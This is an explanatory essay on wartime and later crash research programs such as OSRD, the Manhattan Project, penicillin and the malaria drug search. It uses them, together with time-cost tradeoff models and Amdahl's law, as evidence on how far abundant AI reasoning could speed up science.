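# Crash Science Programs as Evidence on How Fast Science Can Go

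## What are crash science programs, and what can they show about speed limits?

A crash program is a research and development effort that puts speed ahead of cost and whose sponsor supplies nearly all the money and staff it can use. Governments have rarely treated science this way. The best-known cases come from the Second World War, when the United States created the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) to put civilian scientists to work on military problems. Gross and Sampat (2020), in *Organizing Crisis Innovation*, call OSRD's effort a "crash innovation program". OSRD ran the American work on microwave radar, promoted the mass production of penicillin, and directed the early research on atomic fission that the Army then took over as the Manhattan Project. Later crash programs produced the hydrogen bomb, the Apollo Moon landings and the COVID-19 vaccines.

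These programs are useful evidence on how fast science can go because money and staff limited them less than they limit ordinary research. An ordinary project may last ten years because its grant pays for only two people, so we can learn little from its length about how fast the problem could be solved. The wartime programs had thousands of people and very large budgets, and most still took about three years.

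Forecasters of AI progress care about crash programs because cheap machine reasoning would resemble a huge addition of skilled staff, and these programs are the closest historical parallel. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026) assumes that machines do nearly all computer-based scientific work better and more cheaply than people, and argues that physical experiments, validation and institutional decisions would then hold science back. We can partly check this claim against the history of crash programs.

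### The cases and their dates

| Case | Starting date | Finishing date | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave radar | 10 November 1940 (research begins at MIT) | 1943 (work shifts toward production) | 2 to 3 years |
| Penicillin | 1941 (Oxford's Howard Florey seeks American help) | June 1944 (US output reaches 117.5 billion units a month) | about 3 years |
| Atomic bomb | December 1941 (all-out effort begins) | 16 July 1945 (first test) | 3 years 7 months |
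| Hydrogen bomb | 31 January 1950 (President Truman's order) | 1 November 1952 (first full-scale test) | 2 years 9 months |
| Apollo | May 1961 (President Kennedy sets the goal) | July 1969 (first landing) | 8 years 2 months |
| Human genome | October 1990 (official start) | April 2003 (official completion) | 12 years 6 months |
| COVID-19 vaccines | January 2020 (publication of the viral sequence) | December 2020 (first US emergency authorization) | 11 months |

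Each duration depends a good deal on the starting date chosen. The atomic bomb took about six years counting from the summer of 1939, when President Roosevelt appointed a committee on uranium, but little more than two counting from 1 May 1943, when OSRD handed its fission work to the Army. The vaccines took eleven months from the viral sequence but only seven from the announcement of the American vaccine program, Operation Warp Speed. President Trump announced it on 15 May 2020, according to LSE's *Calls for new Manhattan Projects overlook crucial aspects of the World War* (2023). Radar has no natural finishing date, because engineers kept developing new sets until the end of the war.

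The Human Genome Project, the public effort to sequence all of human DNA, fits the definition least well. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, put its cost at the equivalent of $400 million a year. They estimate that a program with the Manhattan Project's peak share of the American economy would have cost about $80 billion a year in 2020, two hundred times as much. The genome project is better used as a comparison, because it was a large project with a clear goal that was not driven by war.

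### What sets a finishing date

The binding constraint of a program is the factor that sets its finishing date, and the only one that would bring that date forward if relaxed. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gives the example that more pilots are of little use to an air force that has run out of planes (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*, 2024).

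In a project with many steps, the constraint lies somewhere on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must be done one after another. The project can't take less time than this chain. When a family cooks a roast dinner, the two hours in the oven determine when they eat, and peeling the potatoes faster won't make dinner ready sooner.

*Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (Kelley and Walker, 1959) gives a method for scheduling jobs that must be done in a certain order. Builders must put up the forms before they pour the concrete, for example, and the method draws each such ordering as an arrow in a network. The points where arrows meet are events. To find the earliest time an event can occur, a planner adds the duration of each job leading into it to that job's earliest start time, then takes the largest sum, because the event can't occur until all those jobs are done. A second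 calculation works backward from the finishing date to find the latest time each event can occur without delaying the project. If the time available for a job equals its duration, the job is critical, and delaying it by a week delays the whole project by a week. The other jobs have slack. Kelley and Walker also assign every job a "crash duration", the shortest time in which it can be done. In their terms, a crash program is an attempt to complete a whole research effort in its crash duration, and the historical question is what makes up that minimum time.

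Much of the time research takes is serial time, spent waiting for the result of an earlier step or for a physical or biological process to run. Adding people does not shorten this wait, just as a second baker does not make dough rise sooner.

Scaling up a laboratory process to production volume is the other recurring source of delay, because larger volumes can require different equipment, timing and facilities. In December 1942 physicists in Chicago achieved the first controlled nuclear chain reaction, but their experimental reactor would have had to run for 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb, as Gross and Sampat note.

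### The inference and where it is weak

If a step still took months when money and staff were nearly unlimited, then something other than money or staff determined how long it took. This inference needs to be tested against the cases.

The evidence from crash programs is strong partly because of how the sponsors spent the money. Besides hiring people, they paid to run steps at the same time that would normally run one after another. In May 1942 OSRD was pursuing five methods of making bomb material. Trying several methods at once, so that the goal is reached as soon as one succeeds, is called using parallel approaches. OSRD's scientists also proposed pilot plants for all five methods before anyone had shown that any of them would work. Starting a later stage before the earlier one has delivered its results is called overlapping, and it removes waiting that an ordinary project would accept.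 A delay that remained despite these measures is better evidence of a real limit than a delay in a project that nobody was hurrying.

Money was never quite unlimited, though. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) calculates that spending on the Manhattan Project and Apollo each peaked at about 0.4 percent of gross domestic product, a large share for one project but far less than a rich country could spend. Congressional leaders gave the bomb virtually unlimited funding only in February 1944, about two years after the all-out effort began. Still, the government kept paying as costs outgrew the first estimate of about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, and the final bill through 1946 was $2.2 billion. A shortage of money may have slowed particular steps, but it is unlikely to explain most of the three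 and a half years.

The supply of people is a more serious difficulty. By October 1941, before the United States had entered the war, OSRD's research had involved 78 percent of the country's top physicists and 52 percent of its top chemists. At least two members of its parent committee doubted whether uranium research should get many of "the limited group of first-rate physicists". No budget could enlarge that group within a year. So when a wartime step took a long time, the cause probably wasn't a lack of money, but it may have been a lack of cognitive labor (work done by thinking, calculating, designing and writing, as opposed to handling materials or waiting for results). Applying the lesson to a world with abundant machine reasoning requires working out, case by case, whether a delay came from a lack of cognitive labor or from the time needed to handle materials and wait for results.

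The other weakness is that people remember these programs because they succeeded. Levin and Maas recall the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the American defense research agency DARPA spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 trying to build something like general machine intelligence. DARPA had misjudged how close the field was. American energy research after the oil shocks of the 1970s received more money, averaging $7 billion a year in 2008 dollars between 1975 and 1980, the same as Apollo's average. The Congressional Research Service reports that observers generally rate it below Apollo and the bomb. It struggled partly because it had several goals, some of them in conflict.

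A list of famous successes therefore favors problems that were ready to be solved. James Conant, one of OSRD's leaders, held that research in a crisis must draw on "the basic knowledge at hand". Gross and Sampat (2022) use his remark in *Crisis Innovation* to distinguish crisis research from peacetime research. Most of the cases are thus much better evidence of how quickly people can turn known science into working technology than of how quickly they can discover the science.

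### Five kinds of remaining limit

With money and staff set aside, the delays that remain fall into five kinds.

The most obvious limit on the speed of science is the time that physical or biological processes take. Adding people to a laboratory doesn't make mold grow faster or shorten the weeks a vaccinated volunteer needs to develop an immune response.

Money does remove one limit, production capacity, but only after the time it takes to design a plant, build it and get it running properly. Penicillin is the clearest case. In December 1943, American firms made 425 million units, enough for about 425 patients at roughly a million units each. Six months later, they made enough for more than 100,000 patients.

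Spending more does not help when an idea is missing, because nobody knows what to build. Levin and Maas suggest that even if the United States had devoted 40 percent of its economy to military nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably still have had no bomb by 1935. Physicists had not yet discovered fission, so there was no list of sub-problems to assign. Levin and Maas use the term "surface area" for how readily a problem divides into parts that many people can work on at once. Their 1932 example is a thought experiment that nobody can test. The wartime attempt to synthesize penicillin, instead of growing it in mold, is stronger evidence. OSRD enlisted nine firms, two universities and the Department of Agriculture. Some of the scientists promised results in months, but the program ended without replacing the mold.

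Testing for reliability takes time because a device or drug that worked once may fail in use. This time resembles process time, and the two are hard to separate in a vaccine trial, where investigators must wait until enough volunteers have fallen ill to compare the groups. But unlike the time mold takes to grow, the length of a test also depends on how sure the user wants to be, so a sponsor can shorten it by accepting more risk.

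The last kind of limit comes from organization and regulation. OSRD's parent committee at first claimed the sole right to decide who would own the inventions made under its contracts, and several firms refused to sign until it changed the clause. To save time, contractors almost always began work under letters of intent, weeks or months before the contracts were ready. Because nature doesn't impose such delays, they are in principle the easiest to remove, though a safety review that looks like mere delay may be necessary.

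Other writers categorize the speed limits differently. Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, also has five categories, but he combines verification and regulation, and two of his categories, deep intelligence and routine labor, cover things that crash programs bought in bulk. DeBardeleben has four, including selection, the choice of which questions deserve an experiment. Selection hardly appears in the history of crash programs because the sponsor had already made the largest choice, such as to build a bomb or land on the Moon. These cases are therefore nearly useless as evidence of how long a field needs to find the right question.

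### Amdahl's law

How much a remaining limit matters depends on its share of the total time. The standard way to express this comes from computer design. Amdahl (1967) argued that engineers could not keep making computers faster just by connecting more processors. About 40 percent of the instructions that computers executed managed data, and this work seemed to be sequential, so extra processors would not speed it up. He thought engineers might halve that share but were unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. This overhead alone would then limit the speedup to a factor of five to seven.

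His paper contains no equations, but the argument fits in one line. Let the original duration be 1. Let f be the share of that time that can be accelerated, and S the factor by which it accelerates. The untouched part still takes 1 − f, the accelerated part now takes f/S, and the speed-up is the old duration divided by the new one:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/S)

If nine years of a ten-year program can be accelerated and one cannot, f = 0.9. With S = 10, the nine years shrink to 0.9, the program takes 1.9 years, and the speed-up is 5.3. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) gives S = 100 as a plausible upper bound for cognitive research tasks. At that value, the program takes 1.09 years and the speed-up is 9.2. With S = 1,000, the speed-up is 9.9. However large S becomes, the speed-up never exceeds 1/(1 − f), which is 10, because one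 year of the program cannot be accelerated.

The arithmetic is certain, but the value of f is open to dispute. Duraisamy guesses that 90 percent of the bottleneck in pure mathematics is open to AI, which gives the ceiling of 10, and perhaps 30 percent in commercial aviation, which gives 1.4. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) uses the same 90 percent for science as a whole to explain Amodei's forecast that AI could compress a century of biological progress into five to ten years. The match is weaker than the paper claims, because a ceiling of 10 turns a century into ten years at best, and five years would need a ceiling of 20, or f = 0.95. The paper also puts insight in the 10 percent that cannot be sped up, and counts assays and screening as routine work that can. DeBardeleben expects nearly the reverse, with reasoning abundant and experiments scarce. The formula is consistent with both views,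 so choosing between them requires evidence about what people were actually waiting for.

Two of the formula's assumptions need care when it is applied to research rather than computing. The first is that the slow part is fixed, but better thinking may reduce the number of experiments needed. DeBardeleben points out that a well-validated simulation can rule out many candidates before they reach the laboratory. The second is that the two kinds of work happen one after the other, but in real programs they often run side by side. The share f should therefore be measured along the critical path, not by counting working hours. Suppose a laboratory's staff spend nine tenths of their hours on analysis, all of it while cultures grow. Counting hours would give f = 0.9 and a tenfold gain, but if everyone is waiting for the cultures, faster analysis would save no time.

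## How does extra money shorten research, and where do the savings stop?

Extra money shortens research mainly by paying for more people, overlapping stages and parallel approaches. Each extra dollar saves less time as spending rises, and the savings stop when money can't shorten the critical path any further. Economists who studied American weapons programs around 1960 worked out much of this theory. They called the relation between a project's duration and its cost the time-cost tradeoff.

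Peck and Scherer (1962) argued in *The Weapons Acquisition Process*, using histories of twelve weapon programs and seven commercial products, that a sponsor could finish a project sooner, but that each further month saved usually cost more. The sponsor should keep speeding the project up until the next month saved would cost more than it was worth. A government at war values a month very highly, so it will pay to save time when a company would not.

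### What each way of buying time wastes

Adding people works best when a task divides easily into parts. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) restates the 1962 argument that each new member contributes less as the team grows. People who have too little useful work to do waste their time.

Adding people can even delay a project. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, argued in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding staff to a late software project makes it later, a claim known as Brooks's law. Newcomers have to learn the job from people who would otherwise be doing it, and a larger team takes more effort to coordinate. Suppose ten programmers have two months of work left, and their manager hires five more. If training the newcomers takes up half of the ten programmers' time for a month, the team completes only five of the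 remaining twenty person-months in that month. The other fifteen person-months then take all fifteen people a second month. The project still takes two months, and any extra time spent coordinating the larger team delays it further.

Brooks based his law on his own experience, not on a measured sample of projects, and he admitted that it was an oversimplification. It also concerns hiring near the end of a project, when little time remains to make up for the time spent on training. A crash program that recruits at the start has years to do so.

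When stages of a project overlap, people have to work without information they would normally have. A company that starts building a factory before its laboratory has settled the process may have to tear out equipment when the results arrive. Starting earlier can save more time, but it also requires more guessing.

A sponsor that funds several approaches in parallel wastes the money spent on those it later abandons. OSRD accepted that waste when it pursued five methods of making bomb material. In return, one bad choice of method could not delay the whole program. Some of the extra spending may also improve quality, because a sponsor with two working designs can choose the better one.

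### Nelson's fighter aircraft

Richard Nelson, working at RAND, a research organization that advised the US Air Force, studied how many parallel approaches to a problem are worth paying for. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) concluded that the case for parallel approaches was clearest when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, did not know which design was best, and could build prototypes for little money compared with the cost of the whole system.

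In a 1961 article, which Scherer retells, Nelson gave the example of a new fighter aircraft. Building and flying a prototype takes 20 months and costs $10 million. The tests show whether the design is good or poor. The probability that it is good is 0.4, and a good design needs another 20 months and $50 million. A poor one also works in the end, but needs another 50 months and $100 million. With one prototype, the expected time is 20 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 50 = 58 months.

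With two prototypes, the Air Force ends up with a poor design only if both are poor, a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The expected time falls to 50.8 months. The expected cost also falls, from $90 million to $88 million, because the second prototype costs less than it is expected to save on development. Beyond two prototypes, saving more time raises the expected cost. The table gives the results for one to five prototypes. The last column is calculated from Nelson's figures.

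| Prototypes | Expected time (months) | Expected cost ($ million) | Price of each month saved by the last prototype ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.0 | 90.0 | |
| 2 | 50.8 | 88.0 | none, since cost falls |
| 3 | 46.5 | 90.8 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 43.9 | 96.5 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 42.3 | 103.9 | 4.8 |

If the Air Force would pay $1 million to save a month, as Nelson assumed, it should build three prototypes, because a fourth would cost more than $2 million for each month it saved.

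His figures also imply a floor. Whatever happens, the program spends 20 months on prototypes and at least 20 on further development, which makes 40. It needs another 30 months only if every prototype is poor. With k prototypes, the probability of that is 0.6 multiplied by itself k times, so:

expected time = 40 + 30 × 0.6^k months

This formula follows arithmetically from Nelson's figures. As k grows, the second term shrinks toward zero, but the first stays at 40 months. Ten prototypes would take 40.2 months and cost about $150 million, and a thousand would still take 40 months. The largest possible speed-up over a single prototype is 58/40, or 1.45 times.

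Extra prototypes don't make any one aircraft quicker to develop. An Air Force that built one prototype and got lucky would also finish in 40 months. Parallel approaches reduce the chance of a slow outcome, so they save the most time when the approaches differ widely and nobody can tell in advance which is best. They save no time when everyone already knows the best method.

To go below 40 months, the Air Force would have to shorten the stages or overlap them. If it began full development halfway through the prototype tests, it could finish in 30 months. But it wouldn't yet know which design was good, so to be reasonably sure of finishing that early, it would have to begin full development, the expensive stage, on several designs at once.

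Scherer objects that Nelson compared parallel prototypes only with a single prototype. The Air Force could instead build one and start a second only if the first proved poor. For a sequence of up to three prototypes, Scherer calculates an expected cost of $80.4 million and an expected time of 65.7 months, which is cheaper but slower than any of the parallel plans. Building all three at once would save about 19 months and cost about $10 million more.

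### Why the last savings cost the most

In Nelson's example, every design works eventually, but researchers often have many things to try, each with a low chance of working. Thomas Edison is said to have tested 1,600 materials for the filament of his electric lamp. Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, built a model for such cases.

He assumed that each approach takes one period, costs the same and fails with probability q, whatever happens to the others. One success is enough. All N approaches fail with probability q^N, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

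probability of success = 1 − q^N

If each of ten approaches has a 0.2 chance of success, then q is 0.8 and the project succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8^10, or 0.89. This probability is the same whether the sponsor runs the ten together or one after another, but the time and cost differ because a sponsor that works in sequence can stop at the first success. The table applies Scherer's formulas to four ways of scheduling the ten approaches. A project ends when one approach works or all ten have failed.

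| Approaches run at once | Expected time (periods) | Expected cost (in approaches paid for) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 10.0 |

On average, running approaches in pairs instead of one at a time saves two periods and adds only half the cost of one approach. Running all ten at once instead of in two groups of five saves a third of a period and adds the cost of more than three approaches. A sponsor that runs all ten together always pays for the second five, though it would need them only if the first five all failed, which happens about one time in three. Expected cost therefore rises faster and faster as the sponsor cuts the time. The project still takes at least one period, however many approaches run at once, because each approach takes that long.

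Hurrying adds the most to a project's cost when the sponsor can't accept failure. Scherer found that running all the trials in one period instead of spreading them over 25 periods multiplies the cost by about 4.3 if the project is planned for a 99 percent chance of success, but only by 1.4 if it is planned for a 50 percent chance. Sponsors of crash programs usually wanted both speed and near certainty.

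A sponsor that cares about profit would normally keep some trials in reserve. In his 2011 paper, Scherer considered trials that cost $1,000 each and have a 1 percent chance of success, with a success worth $25,000 a year. Spreading them over two years instead of one raised expected profit substantially but lengthened the expected search from 1 year to 1.42 years. Adding a third or fourth year made little further difference to profit.

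### Learning favors working in sequence

Researchers often learn from a failed trial what to try next, which the discussion so far has left out. As an invented example, suppose two approaches each have a 0.2 chance of success, but if the first fails, researchers can use what they learned to redesign the second and raise its chance to 0.5. If both run at once, the chance of at least one success is 0.36. In sequence, it is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.6. A sponsor that runs both at once to save time spends just as much on the two trials and is more likely to end up with nothing.

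Scherer pointed out in 1966 that trials started at the same time can't benefit from one another's results. Learning from earlier trials therefore reduces the cost and time of running them in sequence, but it doesn't shorten the fastest schedule, in which they all start together. Spending more can still save time, but hurrying now also gives up the savings from learning. This accounts for some of the time research spends on trials run one after another.

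Learning within a team may also be hard to rush. Srikanth, Anand and Stan (2021), in *The origins of time compression diseconomies*, found that UK fertility clinics that accumulated experience faster had lower success rates, and that the effect was worse in clinics that mainly treated complex cases. This evidence is only indirect, because it is an association found in medical practice rather than research.

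Teams working at the same time can also help each other by exchanging ideas, sharing costly equipment and competing. Scherer thought these benefits would seldom outweigh the savings from working in sequence, though he admitted there was little evidence. He also warned that parallel teams within one organization tend to follow the ideas its leaders favor. If ten approaches share a mistaken assumption, they may all fail together, so the formula 1 − q^N would overstate the chance of success.

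### Was the fastest route also the cheapest?

Scherer recalls that General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's ballistic missile program, insisted at an informal meeting in the early 1960s that the fastest approach was also the cheapest.

Schriever had a reasonable point about slow projects. A missile program must pay for its managers, offices and test sites every month, whether or not the engineers make progress. Peck and Scherer's cost curve allowed for this. Speeding up a very slow project saves money at first because it cuts these standing costs, but beyond a certain pace, going faster costs more. Schriever could therefore have been right about many projects but wrong about one that was already moving fast.

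More recent evidence from industry partly supports him. Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida (2018), in *Time compression (dis)economies*, estimated how cost varied with speed in 459 oil and gas investment projects from 1997 to 2010. About 88 percent would have cost less if the companies had carried them out faster. On average, finishing a month sooner would have saved $6.3 million. But companies have much less to discover when they invest in physical assets than when they do research, so the study is better evidence about standing costs and delay than about learning.

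Thomas Marschak, an economist who had worked with Nelson at RAND, published theorems on the question in 1967. According to Scherer, they showed that parallel approaches could produce the expected tradeoff between time and money, but that important exceptions could exist. Nelson's second prototype is at least a partial exception because it saves both, but it is no longer an exception when the Air Force can also build prototypes in sequence.

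If ordinary projects run slower than their cheapest pace, part of the time a crash program saves comes from better management and fewer idle months, which a sponsor could get without spending more. The rest comes from the costly methods that Peck and Scherer described. A crash program that finishes much faster than a badly run project is therefore weak evidence that money can speed up a well-run one.

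### What researchers have measured in companies

The tradeoff between speed and cost is hard to measure in real research because a company normally develops a product only once, so nobody sees what the same project would have cost at a different speed.

Edwin Mansfield, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, made one of the most direct attempts to answer this question. In *The Anatomy of the Product-Innovation Process*, Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971) asked how much sooner companies could bring a product to market by spending more, and presented data on the time-cost tradeoff for 29 product innovations. In a companion chapter, *The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision* (1971), they examined what determines the elasticity of cost with respect to time, which is the percentage change in cost for a one percent change in duration. They also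 examined how far companies overlapped the stages of each project and how this affected costs.

They then compared the projects' actual durations with the durations that would have maximized expected profit. This comparison is valid only if the managers' estimates were correct. Managers know their own projects well, but they had to judge what would have happened at speeds they never observed.

Records of many finished projects don't rely on that kind of judgment, but they have a different weakness. *IR&D Project Data and Theories of R&D Investment* (Lichtenberg, 1988) used a Defense Department database of thousands of research projects that contractors had carried out since the late 1970s. A typical project employed about one professional for 1.4 years. In basic research, projects that lasted 1 percent longer used about 1.27 percent more staff time in total.

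Hard problems take longer and need more work, and the projects that lasted longest were probably harder than the others. We therefore can't conclude from them that hurrying a project saves labor. To estimate how hurrying affects the labor a project needs, we would have to compare projects of the same difficulty, but the difficulty of a research problem is rarely clear until someone has solved it.

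## How did the wartime research office organize science for speed?

OSRD saved time mainly by cutting the waits between steps of research, such as the wait for a contract before work could start. It mostly applied existing science and did little to speed up discovery.

In mid-June 1940, as France was falling to Germany, the engineer Vannevar Bush took President Roosevelt a one-page plan to put civilian scientists to work on weapons. Roosevelt created the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) on 27 June and made Bush its chairman. The committee began with eight members and no staff. It decided early on to pay universities and firms to do the research in their own buildings, and within a year it had placed more than 200 contracts.

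The committee had neither the authority nor the money to carry its results into development and production, as the Library of Congress guide *Technical Reports and Standards* explains. It also did no medical research, although disease had killed more American servicemen than battle wounds in nearly every earlier war. On 28 June 1941 Roosevelt therefore created OSRD, with Bush as director. The new office could also coordinate research between the military branches, as Prologue Magazine points out. Its two research arms were the NDRC, now under James Conant, and a new Committee on Medical Research.

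At its peak, OSRD had about 1,500 staff, 850 of them full-time paid employees, while tens of thousands of scientists worked for its contractors. It signed more than 2,500 contracts. Its annual spending rose from $6.2 million in the year to June 1941 to $142.5 million two years later, and its total spending reached $536 million (Gross and Sampat 2021, *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19*). That total is worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. The Manhattan Project cost about four times as much.

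### Starting work quickly

Military need decided what OSRD worked on. In the NDRC's sections, civilian specialists and officers who knew the problems at the front drafted proposals together. The NDRC voted on the proposals every week, and Bush could approve an urgent request on the spot. Working with officers from the start made scientists less likely to spend a year on a device the Army didn't want or couldn't use. The medical committee left more of the choice of projects to scientists, who sent in proposals for panels of experts to grade.

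In the summer of 1940, the NDRC surveyed universities and listed their equipment, staff and current research so that it wouldn't have to search for a suitable laboratory for each project. Its officials called the list "the Bible". They favored places that could start with the fewest new people and the least new equipment, even though this concentrated the money. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) received 23 percent of OSRD's research spending, and the top ten universities together received over 60 percent.

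OSRD paid for research instead of a fixed product. A contractor agreed to study a problem and report its findings by a certain date, but chose its own methods. Nobody can write an exact specification for a device that doesn't exist yet, and OSRD would have had to renegotiate a fixed one whenever an experiment changed the plan. Contracts usually ran for about six months, and OSRD informally agreed to extend them if the work went well. Bush recalled that the committee could review a project within a week and that he could authorize it the next day. MIT's radar researchers started work several months before their contract was final.

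OSRD also paid overhead, a share of the contractor's general costs, such as buildings and administration. At first it added 50 percent of labor costs for universities and 100 percent for firms. Gross and Sampat (2021), in *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy*, say that these generous rates made it worthwhile for contractors to lend their best people. When OSRD's accountants reviewed the largest contractors after the war, they found that it had paid about half of them too much overhead and a tenth of them too little. In effect, OSRD accepted some overpayment so that it didn't have to settle every contractor's true costs before work began.

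OSRD's patent terms saved time only after the NDRC had settled its dispute with the firms that refused to sign. The new clause gave the contractor the first right to patent an invention and let the government make and use it for military purposes without paying royalties. This gave firms a reason to join, and it let the military order a device from another manufacturer without first bargaining with the inventor. In the big university laboratories, where OSRD supplied much of the equipment and staff, the government normally kept the patents.

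### From the laboratory to the front

OSRD pursued several approaches at once for atomic fission and penicillin, so it didn't have to wait for one to fail before trying another. It used this strategy much less for radar, where engineers already understood the basic principles.

Scientists can also lose time by repeating work others have already done. The medical committee reduced this by holding meetings of researchers and circulating progress reports. From the autumn of 1940, American and British scientists also exchanged designs and prototypes, which gave the Americans the cavity magnetron, the part their radar program depended on. Because of secrecy, however, NDRC divisions could share with each other only the information that the work required.

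Once a prototype worked, a special office looked for a manufacturer to build enough copies for a field test. A radar test might need only one set, while a rocket test could need thousands of rounds. These small runs let the military try a device before a factory was ready to mass-produce it.

Without expert help, military testers often misused new equipment or drew the wrong conclusions from a trial, so one bad trial could delay a good device by months. OSRD began sending scientists to the front to run tests, train users and report faults back to the laboratory, which made such delays less likely.

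The system had many coordination problems. Gross and Sampat's *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (2022) describes research divisions fighting over projects that spanned their fields, such as radar-guided guns. The Naval Research Laboratory saw the NDRC as a competitor, and the military replaced its liaison officers so often that cooperation suffered.

### What OSRD left alone

OSRD funded little basic research, such as early measurements of the constants of nuclear fission. Conant wrote that the war mostly suspended advances in pure science. All four programs that Gross and Sampat study (radar, fission, penicillin and malaria) started from existing basic science.

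After the war, Bush used this experience to argue that governments should fund basic research in peacetime. The policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz has called Bush's claim that curiosity-driven research produces technology a "bald-faced but beautiful lie". An essay in The New Atlantis (2020) defends Bush, citing the long and unpredictable paths that led to the war's famous technologies. The wartime cases show that those technologies needed earlier discoveries, but not that undirected research is the best way to make such discoveries, because nobody ran a directed program for comparison.

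These programs began late in the process, which matters more for the question of speed. Alexander Fleming reported in 1929 that a mold stopped bacteria from growing, and American firms were mass-producing penicillin by June 1944. The crash program covered only about three of those fifteen years.

### The search for malaria drugs

The malaria program is the clearest example of central coordination. American troops were fighting in regions where malaria was common, and the standard treatment was quinine, which is made from cinchona bark. The United States lost nearly all its quinine supply when Japan seized Java in 1942.

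One substitute, atabrine, was already on the market. German chemists had developed it before the war, but the American version upset soldiers' stomachs and discolored their skin, and many refused to take it. American manufacturers used slightly different materials and methods from the Germans, so nobody knew whether the drug itself or the way they made it caused these side effects. The medical committee paid researchers to check the drug's purity, try different doses and find better ways to measure its effects.

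At the same time, the committee organized a search for something better. Its staff kept a central survey of compounds, divided the testing among laboratories and distributed standard test methods. Promising compounds went from chemical synthesis to animal tests, and a few went on to human trials. More than 100 firms and institutions contributed, many of the firms without a formal contract. The organizers let firms submit compounds in confidence, to persuade them to share those they considered their own property. Bush wanted more open sharing, but the program's leader, William Mansfield Clark, put more weight on protecting the firms.

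An invented example shows how much duplicated work such a survey can prevent. Suppose ten laboratories each choose 100 compounds at random from the same list of 1,000 and don't tell each other which. The chance that all ten miss a particular compound is 0.9^10, or about 0.35, so their 1,000 tests would cover only about 650 different compounds. If a central office divided the list, the same number of tests would cover all 1,000. Without that division, more work would be duplicated if every laboratory preferred the same promising compounds, and less if the list were much longer.

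By the end of the war, the program had supported research on over 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people. It produced chloroquine, which came too late for the war but became a major malaria treatment afterward. Atabrine protected the troops during the war. Researchers established in 1943 that it was safe and effective, and General Douglas MacArthur in effect ordered his soldiers to take it. Malaria cases had fallen sharply by 1944.

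The program got its quickest result by settling practical questions about a known drug. Finding, testing and producing a new one took too long to be of use in the war, even with many laboratories sharing the search. The military also saved time in a way laboratories could not, because it could order its patients to take the drug.

### What carries over to other crises

Gross and Sampat use these cases to build a framework for planning research in a crisis. A sponsor first asks whether the main obstacle is finding a solution or producing a known one. Several other choices depend on the problem, and the table shows how OSRD's programs differed on three of them.

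| Choice | What it depends on | Radar | Fission | Penicillin | Malaria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One approach or several? | How uncertain the solution is | One | Several | Several | Several |
| A few laboratories or many? | How easily the work divides | Few | Few | Mixed | Many |
| Invest in production before research is finished? | How urgent the need is and how slow the scale-up | No | Yes | Yes | No |

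The sponsor must also decide who owns the patents and how closely to coordinate the work. Coordination helps most when one team's results are useful to another, or when the work has one large user to consult. OSRD coordinated all four programs closely.

Gross and Sampat think this way of choosing applies to other urgent problems. They also justify spending that would look wasteful in normal times, because spending too little on research in a crisis usually does far more harm than spending too much. Paying for duplicate efforts can therefore be sensible. They also see value in having one agency oversee the whole range of problems. They argue that during the COVID-19 pandemic, the United States had a crash program for vaccines but nothing similar for diagnostics, treatments or school safety.

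They are more cautious about copying OSRD's exact methods. OSRD had one main customer, the military, which set the requirements, bought the product and controlled its use. A program against climate change would have to satisfy many firms and households with different needs. The war also gave scientists an unusual reason to leave their own work. The country drafted more than 10 million men, and nearly every scientist had friends or relatives in uniform.

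OSRD also had a head start, because the NDRC had begun work almost 18 months before the United States entered the war. American science was small enough that Bush's circle knew most of the best people. OSRD worked before ethics boards existed, and some of its medical researchers tested treatments on prisoners and people in institutions. Today's rules would forbid that, so a modern program couldn't and shouldn't match all of OSRD's speed.

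### Was it organization or money?

Gross and Sampat admit that nobody can know which features of the wartime effort were essential, because there is no second version of the war to compare it with. Much of the evidence also comes from insiders, such as Bush and OSRD's executive secretary, Irvin Stewart, who had views about how governments should fund science after the war.

The small budgets of some OSRD programs suggest that organization, and not just money, sped up the work. OSRD's radar contracts came to about $157 million, but its malaria contracts came to only about $5 million and its penicillin contracts to less than $3 million. Firms paid for much of the penicillin work themselves, though, so OSRD's budget understates what that program cost. One historian wrote that by 1942 malaria research moved faster in one year than in the previous ten, but the earlier American effort had been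 both disorganized and short of money. The war changed both at once, so this comparison can't separate the effect of organization from that of money.

Central control may not have been essential either. Britain divided its wartime research among many groups, and British scientists still produced the cavity magnetron.

Many of OSRD's time-saving rules worked only because it could spend freely. It could overpay for overhead or fund a rival team without worrying much about waste. Some of the administrative time savings were probably small compared with the length of the programs. A six-month wait for a contract would have stretched a three-year program to three and a half years, so starting at once would have sped it up by less than 20%.

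Organization probably mattered most in deciding who worked on what. More funding could not quickly produce more first-rate physicists, but OSRD ranked its projects so that it could move existing physicists to the most urgent problems. They had to leave other research, and some of that research stopped. The speed of the wartime programs therefore overstates how much faster American science as a whole was moving.

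## What set the pace of microwave radar development?

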